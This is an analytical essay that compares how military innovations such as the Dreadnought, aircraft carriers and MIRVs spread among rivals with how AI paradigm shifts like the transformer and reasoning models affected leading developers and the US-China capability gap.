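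The difference in timing is large. Germany finished the *Nassau* less than three years after the *Dreadnought*, while the J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Hit rates at Jutland depended on visibility and training as well as equipment. Gilli and Gilli also argue that Krupp's armour was better than the older Harvey type, but British yards adopted Krupp's process before the *Dreadnought*, so the example shows knowledge moving from Germany to Britain. They put China's saving on each aircraft at 14 to 20%, but their own prices, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30%.

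A larger problem is that Germany started much closer to the leader than China did. Germany had laid down ten battleships in the five years before 1906 to Britain's thirteen, although Gilli and Gilli describe its shipbuilding at the time as relatively backward. China in the late 1990s had mostly built aircraft from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Some of China's delay must come from having further to catch up, and two cases are too few to separate this from the effect of complexity.

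The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was at least ahead of every other country except the United States. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that second place may be worth little in stealth, since a few loose fasteners can expose an aircraft to radar. An imperfect copy of a dreadnought kept far more of its value. The *Nassau* had piston engines and 11-inch guns, and could fire about 5,300 pounds of shell to one side, compared with the *Dreadnought*'s 6,800. Under the square-root rule, it was worth 0.89 of a *Dreadnought* on broadside alone.

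In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady, Andrea and Mauro Gilli said the most common objection to their argument came from political scientists, who thought a sufficiently determined country would always find a way to catch up. They answered that experience takes time to build, however much a government wants the result. Gady objected that a follower need not copy the leader at all, since an anti-ship missile costs around $1 million and an American aircraft carrier about $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepted the point but noted that China is building carriers too, so it presumably doesn't think missiles are enough.

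Their evidence ends in 2018. Since then, China has fitted its own engines to the J-20 and built the aircraft in large numbers. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* claims that China has caught up with the West or even passed it, though an opinion article is weak support for so broad a claim. Still, China's progress suggests more that complexity slows copying than that it makes copying nearly impossible. A long head start helps a leader most if it keeps building, and the United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011.

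### Horowitz on money and organisation

In the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, how far an innovation spreads and whom it helps depend on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. He puts less weight on whether a country can copy the hardware. An expensive innovation that requires little reorganisation favours rich countries, including the existing leader. One that requires a lot of reorganisation favours newer or more flexible forces, because successful organisations find it hard to change.

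Horowitz tested the theory on battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing, according to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his 2010 book. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but fairly easy to fit into existing forces, and they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Carriers required a lot of both money and reorganisation, so most navies gave up on them or looked for ways to sink them.

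The best contrast with the *Dreadnought* is the aircraft carrier, which Britain also introduced. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that the Royal Navy had the first one in 1918 but thought of its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned carriers into mobile airfields that could attack fleets. Britain had also given control of naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not fully regain it until 1939. The carrier comes closer than the dreadnought to meeting the conditions of the leapfrogging model, because early carriers looked weak to an experienced battleship navy and skill with heavy guns was of little use in running them.

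Horowitz's account of the *Dreadnought* is less convincing. According to the review, he argues that the new type helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because newer naval powers did not have to rebuild or abandon an out-of-date fleet. But Germany also had many pre-dreadnoughts, and Britain could keep its own in service and move crews to the new ships as they arrived. His broader theory seems to fit the outcome better than this account does, since an expensive ship that required little reorganisation should have favoured the richer navy, as it eventually did.

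The suicide-bombing case has attracted the most criticism. Horowitz argued that older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt the tactic because it would have required too much change. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, found that the case no longer supported the theory once they corrected problems in his research design. They thought adoption also depended on how much a group needed the tactic against a technologically superior enemy. Horowitz defended his account, and Gilli and Gilli (2015) answered him in an *Authors’ Response*. The dispute matters here because a state may be able to adopt an innovation without having a reason to. Germany had the money and the organisation for dreadnoughts before 1906 but did not order any until Britain had.

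### Missiles with several warheads

A leader's innovation can make its rival's existing assets worth more. The usual example is the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile send several nuclear warheads to different targets.

The United States began flight tests of multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in August 1968 and put the first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into service in 1970. The Poseidon submarine missile, which usually carried about ten, followed in 1971. The American government wanted more warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them around 1975, so the American head start was about five years.

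Soviet designers, however, had long built much larger land-based missiles. The SS-18, which replaced an earlier heavy missile in the 1970s, could lift a payload of about 8,800 kilograms, compared with about 1,150 for the Minuteman III. When each missile had one warhead, this difference mattered less, because even a large warhead can destroy only one of two missile silos that are far apart. Once a missile could carry several warheads, a larger payload let it hit more targets. The SS-18 carried ten warheads and could have carried more, but the SALT II agreement of 1979 set a limit of ten. Both sides broadly observed the limit, although the United States never ratified the agreement.

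The Soviet Union's experience of building heavy rockets gained value, as did its right under the first SALT agreement of 1972 to keep about 300 launchers for them. The same was not true of the old missile itself, which the SS-18 replaced. The United States had no comparable force of heavy missiles. It could have built one, but it had chosen smaller missiles that were easier to maintain.

By 1990 the effect on land-based missiles was large. The table uses the September 1990 figures that the two governments exchanged for the START treaty, which counted warheads by agreed rules.

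| Deployed in September 1990 | United States | Soviet Union | Who led, and by what ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,000 | 1,398 | Soviet Union, 1.40 |
| Warheads on them | 2,450 | 6,612 | Soviet Union, 2.70 |
| Submarine missiles | 672 | 940 | Soviet Union, 1.40 |
| Warheads on them | 5,760 | 2,804 | United States, 2.05 |
| All these missiles | 1,672 | 2,338 | Soviet Union, 1.40 |
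| All their warheads | 8,210 | 9,416 | Soviet Union, 1.15 |

The 308 SS-18s alone carried 3,080 warheads, more than all American land-based missiles combined and enough to aim three at every American silo. From the mid-1970s, American critics of arms control warned that the Soviet Union might be able to destroy most of these silos in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the United States deployed its MIRVs, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

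But MIRVs also helped the United States at sea. If every missile had carried one warhead, the Soviet Union would have led in both categories. With MIRVs, it led by only 15% in total missile warheads, and the United States was slightly ahead, by 10,563 to 10,271, after adding the treaty's count of bomber weapons. This comparison is rough because both governments would have chosen different numbers of missiles without MIRVs.

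Counting only the silos at risk also overstated the danger to the United States, because about 70% of its missile warheads were on submarines, which were hard to find. About 70% of Soviet missile warheads were on land, so the Soviet Union had more to fear from an attack on its silos as American missiles became more accurate.

MIRVs made a Soviet asset more valuable, and the United States lost its relative position in land-based missiles, though its overall position survived. It lost its lead in the technology itself in the ordinary way, because the Soviet Union learned to make MIRVs too. A ban might have prevented both effects, but the two sides made incompatible proposals in 1970. The United States wanted a ban on testing with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban production but not testing, which would have let it catch up with what the Americans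 already knew.

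## How AI leaders fared after two changes of method

AI developers have twice been through something like the arrival of the *Dreadnought*. Each time, a leading company found a better way to make AI systems, and competitors soon used it too. Such a change of method is often called a paradigm shift. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024. Whether either company brought a reset on itself depends on how much of what it already owned lost its value.

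### How developers make a model

Both changes concern language models, programs that take in and produce text. A model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that determine its output, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. In training, a computer sets these numbers by running the model on an example, measuring the error in the output, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Compute means the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and the chips that supply it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

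Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing and picks up much of the knowledge it contains. Reinforcement learning comes later and needs no text to imitate. The model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before answering.

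### Google and the transformer

Before 2017, most of the best translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra chips do little to speed up processing. The transformer instead relies on attention, which calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to every other word. During training, a computer can make all these comparisons at once. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) reported that a transformer scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier result, and took much less time to train. Most of the eight authors worked at Google.

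OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the published design for pretraining. Its first GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") model came out in June 2018 with 117 million parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, with little change to the basic design. OpenAI was betting that the same kind of model would keep improving as it grew, and in November 2022 it launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on this work.

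Google built BERT on its own invention, the transformer, released it in 2018 and began using it in its search engine a year later. By 2021 Google also had a conversational model, LaMDA, but did not offer it to the general public as a product. The replacement effect is one possible reason, since a chatbot that answers questions could replace searches that bring in advertising money. Google also had more reputation to lose than OpenAI if its chatbot made things up. It is hard to tell how much either mattered. After ChatGPT's success, Google launched a chatbot in March 2023, merged its two main AI laboratories that April and released its first Gemini models in December.

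The transformer affected Google's assets in different ways:

| Google asset in 2017 | What happened to its value |
|---|---|
| Translation systems and other models based on recurrent networks | Mostly lost within a few years |
| Data centres and chips designed for AI | Rose, because transformers could use many chips at once |
| Large collections of text and other data | Rose, though rivals could get much of the text they needed from the web |
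| Researchers | Their skills kept their value, but all eight authors had left by 2023 |
| Advertising revenue | Kept, though it may have made Google more cautious |

Only the recurrent models resemble pre-dreadnoughts, and they were a small part of what Google owned. The transformer was a competence-enhancing change for Google, as the *Dreadnought* was for Britain. OpenAI started with far less money than Google and no large data centres of its own, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and supplied the computers. Germany had no comparable way to hire Britain's gun factories.

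Some of Google's knowledge left with its staff. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the eight authors, joined OpenAI and later helped lead its work on reasoning models. Noam Shazeer left to start a company, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back.

Google's other assets helped it recover. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. On this index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in March 2025 with 144.6, about 2 points ahead of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI passed it a few weeks later. Google was ahead again that November, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 in a later edition of Epoch AI's table. These leads are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had the strongest public models.

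The transformer spread without destroying much of value. Google lost first place for a time because another company built larger transformers sooner and turned them into a popular product. The Royal Navy's experience with aircraft carriers is a closer parallel than the *Dreadnought*, because Britain, like Google, introduced the invention and then let others find the best use for it.

### How DeepSeek matched o1

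OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company published few details of the training and hid most of the model's written reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar results. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download its parameters.

DeepSeek also described how it had made R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. They first made a version called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone, without showing the model any worked solutions. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and a program scored them, mainly on whether the final result was correct. Training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

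advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions need to be hard but not impossible.

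Guo and colleagues repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each. R1-Zero's average score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and included more checking of earlier steps, although nobody had shown it how. But the text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. It then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model further on about 800,000 examples, and applied reinforcement learning again.

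The table gives some of the paper's results. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are ordinary models, and o1 and R1 are reasoning models. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to use from mainland China.

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 759 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
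| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming but scored far lower on factual knowledge. In the same table, GPT-4o, an ordinary model, scored about an eighth as much as o1 in the mathematics contest, but about four fifths as much in fixing software and in factual knowledge. These scores suggest that an old model's remaining value depended heavily on the task, as an old battleship's depended on the range at which it fought.

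The new stage of training was cheap. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it took 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of the base model, V3. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million on V3's final training, so adding reasoning cost about a twentieth as much.

That low price depended on already having V3. The new method started with a pretrained model, the main product of the old method, so good pretrained models became more valuable, whoever owned them. The dreadnought did not make pre-dreadnoughts more valuable, because no yard could convert them cheaply. A better naval parallel is the Admiralty's decision in 1861 to armour half-built wooden battleships.

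OpenAI's chips, staff and data were as useful for reasoning models as for the earlier ones. Its ordinary models became less valuable for some tasks, but it could build their replacements from the same pretraining, and developers replace their models often anyway. This method also spread quickly, and OpenAI had few accumulated assets for it to make obsolete. DeepSeek's researchers had published the group-comparison technique early in 2024, before o1's release, which supports Huntington's view that rivals often reach similar inventions at nearly the same time.

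The shift to reasoning models made existing models fall behind faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. A 14-point gain would take more than two years at the slower rate.

### Amodei's argument that the opening would be brief

R1 caused alarm in the United States, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that R1 had come at an unusual moment and that DeepSeek would find it harder to keep up.

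Amodei observed that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training them. Better techniques also cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability, by his guess about fourfold a year, but developers put the savings into stronger models. Every so often they find something new to spend on. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could afford that. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

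When a method is new, a difference in building rate may not show until the richer side learns how to use its money. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning adds 10 points to a model's score. One company can afford $10 billion and another $100 million, but neither yet knows how to spend more than $1 million usefully, so both spend $1 million and their models score the same. Once both can use their whole budgets, the richer company's model scores 20 points higher.

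Amodei had a stake in the debate, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. He also thought V3 was the more impressive of DeepSeek's two models, though in his view it only came close to American models seven to ten months older. Still, his forecast was specific enough to test. If he was right, fewer companies should have been able to make good reasoning models after 2025, and the gap between American and Chinese models should have grown.

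### Gaps between American and Chinese models

The number of capable companies did not fall. In Epoch AI's figures for April 2026, models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu scored about as high as GPT-5 or slightly higher. DeepSeek was also still competing. All four were well past o1 and R1, though that is easier than keeping up with the best American models.

The gap in scores did grow during 2025. The table compares leading models from each country on the Epoch index:

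| Date | American model | Chinese model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | R1, 139.3 | about 3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | about 4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | about 8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | about 8 |

The scores for January 2025 come from earlier editions of the index, which Epoch revises as it adds results. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the gap's growth from about 3 points to about 8 is only suggestive. It fits Amodei's forecast for the first year, and the gap seems to have stopped growing after that.

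Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from four months to fourteen. DeepSeek took four months to follow the preview of o1 with R1, the same as the shortest lag in that range.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, used a different method and got a similar answer. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April on nine sets of tasks, covering cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumed that the chance of success was

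1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the values that best fitted the results of 35 models, turned them into scores, and drew trend lines through each country's best models. The lines were about eight months apart. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of success, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

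DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only about two months behind. V4 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores on well-known public tests, such as GPQA Diamond, where V4 got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. But on a private CAISI software test, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI has a mandate to support American leadership in AI, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

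Other measurements suggest a smaller gap. An Epoch analysis, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), compared the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, with the best closed models. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an analysis the previous October. It also put the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, and at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

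These figures can differ so much because scores jump when companies release new models. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that analysts can compare a follower with the leading model scoring just above or just below it, or fit smooth lines as CAISI did. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, and more than eight months after GPT-5, which scored slightly lower.

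Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg analysts put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. These figures use different measures, so they do not form a single series. A percentage gap also shrinks when both sides approach full marks, even if one remains much better at harder work.

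In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 most sharply challenged the idea of a steady lag. On one ranking, only the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models beat it, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot charged much less than either company. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported an argument by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. But the government testing in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest leading models at cybersecurity tasks. The ranking and these narrow tests can both be right, but neither establishes how far behind K3 was overall.

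Amodei was partly right. American models kept their lead, which probably widened in 2025. But several Chinese companies continued to make good reasoning models, and by mid-2026 the gap was probably steady or shrinking. The mechanism he described could still be sound if those companies had found a cheaper way to keep up.

### How much the followers copied

One such way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The stronger model might answer thousands of difficult questions, and the developer then trains its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, R1, using the 800,000 examples from R1's training to improve six smaller models that other companies had pretrained.

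It is less clear how much R1 itself benefited from American models. Guo and colleagues write that V3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. The researchers deny deliberately including such answers in the final phase of pretraining. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from the service. R1-Zero's improvement also came from its own scored attempts. Distillation alone therefore seems a poor explanation of R1, though it may have contributed to the base model.

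The practice later became common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for an article carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, published two months after the preview of o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model from Alibaba. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

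Distillation is legal in itself and common in other countries, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July 2026. One official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

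The documents that AsiaOne describes are good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but they cannot show how large the gap would be without distillation. DeepSeek V4's weaker results on private tests are ambiguous too. The model may have learned to imitate American models' answers to familiar questions, or its developers may have prepared it for the public tests.

Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it can shorten the leader's head start but is unlikely on its own to put a follower in front. The follower also still needs chips, and distillation doesn't reproduce everything the stronger model can do. But it may let a follower stay a fairly constant distance behind while spending much less than the leader, which would explain why the gap did not keep growing as Amodei expected.

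American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that some prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. According to Counterpoint Research, the American company Thinking Machines acknowledges that the design of its Inkling model largely follows DeepSeek-V3. The company also acknowledges using data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in the later phase of the model's training.

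## Whether a new AI method would let rivals start level

People who expect a new AI method to reset the race reason much as Arthur Lee did about the *Dreadnought*. Their argument has four premises:

- Most of the leader's advantage lies in assets that suit present methods.
- A new method would remove most of the value of those assets.
- Rivals would learn the new method before the leader or soon after it.
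- Rivals would have the chips, money and people to use it.

"Present methods" here means pretraining a large language model on text and then improving it with reinforcement learning. The transformer and the reasoning model give the second premise little support, because most of the leaders' assets kept their value when each appeared. A larger change might make those assets lose more value, so it helps to consider each one separately.

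### What the leader owns

| Asset | How closely it depends on present methods | Likely value after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Loosely | Mostly kept, unless the new method needs very little compute |
| Trained models | Closely | High if the new method builds on them, low if it starts from nothing |
| Training data | Fairly closely | Kept if the new method learns from text, otherwise much lower |
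| Unpublished techniques | Partly | Kept for running large clusters of chips, lost for details of the old training |
| Staff | Loosely | Kept, as long as they stay |
| Revenue | Closely | Falls if customers move to the new kind of system |
| AI systems that do research | Partly | Kept if they can work on the new method |

Chips resemble shipyards more than ships, since the same chips can train a recurrent network, a transformer or a reasoning model. They do many calculations at once, though, so a method that had to work one step at a time would run poorly on them. Chips also matter after training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes how a model can do a task better by using more compute on it. Some recent models keep improving even with more compute per task than they used in training. A company with more chips can therefore get better results from the same model.

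It is harder to say whether a new method would make existing trained models obsolete. Developers judge pretraining by its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses of several OpenAI models with scores for their general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. So a company that led in pretraining but ignored reasoning could have fallen 12 points behind a rival that trained a weaker base model to reason. But it could have recovered by training its own better model to reason, while owners of pre-dreadnoughts had no such option.

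Data gets less attention than its contribution to AI progress warrants. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newer text cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Anyone could download this text, so a leader's advantage in data comes only from its private data. This includes the tasks it has built for reinforcement learning, of which Anthropic has thousands of sets, according to 凤凰网. Public and private data would both lose value under a method that learned mostly from its own experience.

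Leading companies clearly think their unpublished techniques are worth protecting. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated even to publish the company's loss figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

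Staff keep most of their skills when the method changes, but they are the asset a company can lose most easily. Revenue supports an AI leader less than it supported Britain, because Britain's taxes did not depend on its pre-dreadnoughts, while an AI company earns its money from the models that a new method would replace.

The last asset in the table has no naval counterpart, since a pre-dreadnought could not help design a dreadnought. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the share is below 50%, because Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more chips for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic's models were already improving at least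 twice as fast as they had before AI contributed much to the work. If these models are good at research in general, they should help their owner find a new method or copy one quickly. They would help less if the new method depended on an idea unlike anything they had learned.

Taken together, the assets do not fit the first two premises well. A change of method threatens models, data and revenue much more than the chips and staff a company would use to build the next generation.

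### Sutskever and the return to research

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known case for small challengers in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies enlarged one recipe because they knew it would work. He thought that making everything another hundred times larger would help but would not transform AI. He also thought that current models generalise far worse than people do, and that solving this would take new ideas. He therefore saw AI returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

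He argued that finding a new method takes much less compute than exploiting it. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The original transformer experiments used at most 64 chips, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's chips.

Patel objected that the transformer did not convince people at that size, and that developers adopted it as it kept working at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed. A small company with fifty ideas might therefore not know which one was the next transformer.

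By then, Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion and its valuation had reached $32 billion. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that big companies divide their research among many projects and products, and that much of their other spending goes to serving customers.

A formula that Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of how much the difference matters:

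progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A small company with equally productive researchers but a fifth of the compute would progress about 0.48 times as fast as a larger company (0.2^0.45). With a tenth of the compute, it would progress about 0.35 times as fast. A larger company that splits its effort among several approaches could easily be slower than this on any one of them. So Sutskever's claim that a small company has enough compute to look for a new method seems reasonable.

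The small company might not stay in front, however. Sutskever said that more compute helps to build the best system, and that compute becomes one of the main differences between companies once they all use the same method. His argument supports the third premise more than the fourth. Investors have taken the possibility seriously enough to fund his company, but he expected the kind of AI he described to take 5 to 20 years.

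### Gains that grow with scale

One can be more exact about when a new method would bring a rich developer and a poor one closer together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind a widely used capability score, relates a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F* by a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

*C* = *k* log₁₀ *F* + *b*.

A better method can raise *b*, which helps every developer by the same amount, or raise *k*, which helps those with more compute more. If two developers use the same method, *b* cancels out, and the difference between them is

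*k* log₁₀(*F*₁/*F*₂).

Suppose *k* is 10 and the leader has ten times the rival's compute, which puts the leader 10 points ahead. A new method that raises *b* by 20 lifts both by 20 points and leaves the gap at 10. If the method also raises *k* to 12, the gap widens to 12. So a shared method brings the two level only if *k* falls close to zero, which means that extra compute no longer adds many points. Otherwise the rival needs to have the method to itself. With *k* at 10, a private method worth 20 points would put the rival 10 points ahead until the leader learned it.

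The paper estimates progress by assuming that only *b* changes, and it leaves testing *k* to later work. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important improvements help large developers more. They trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs (the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017) of similar sizes, then measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one.

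Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and added estimates for other improvements:

| Improvement | Reduction in compute needed, at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes, with benefits that do not grow with scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

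For a developer with only 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a millionth as much, the total gain might be 20 times. On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the gain, and both save more at larger budgets. If the next important method behaves the same way, the companies with the most chips will gain the most from it.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments was thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, and a modest error in the trend for LSTMs would change the total a lot. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. But other work supports the general point. Patel and Han think the newer recipes mainly helped by preventing failures that ruin large training runs, which made larger amounts of compute usable at all. That would explain why the recipes saved only a factor of 3.7 in their small experiments.

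DeepSeek made up for a large difference in compute with better methods. Epoch AI notes that the final training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for the largest version of its Llama 3.1. But according to Epoch AI, the most effective of those methods work best at large scale, so a company with eleven times as many chips could have gained even more from them once it had learned them.

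Dependence on scale also makes new methods harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that an improvement can help a large model but have little effect on a small one, or even make it worse. A company that can afford only small experiments might therefore discard a good idea. This problem was less severe for the transformer's inventors, because the transformer was already visibly better than the LSTM at small sizes.

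### Kaplan and METR on what drives progress

Two recent disclosures from leading companies seem to support opposite sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan writes that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 three years earlier. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

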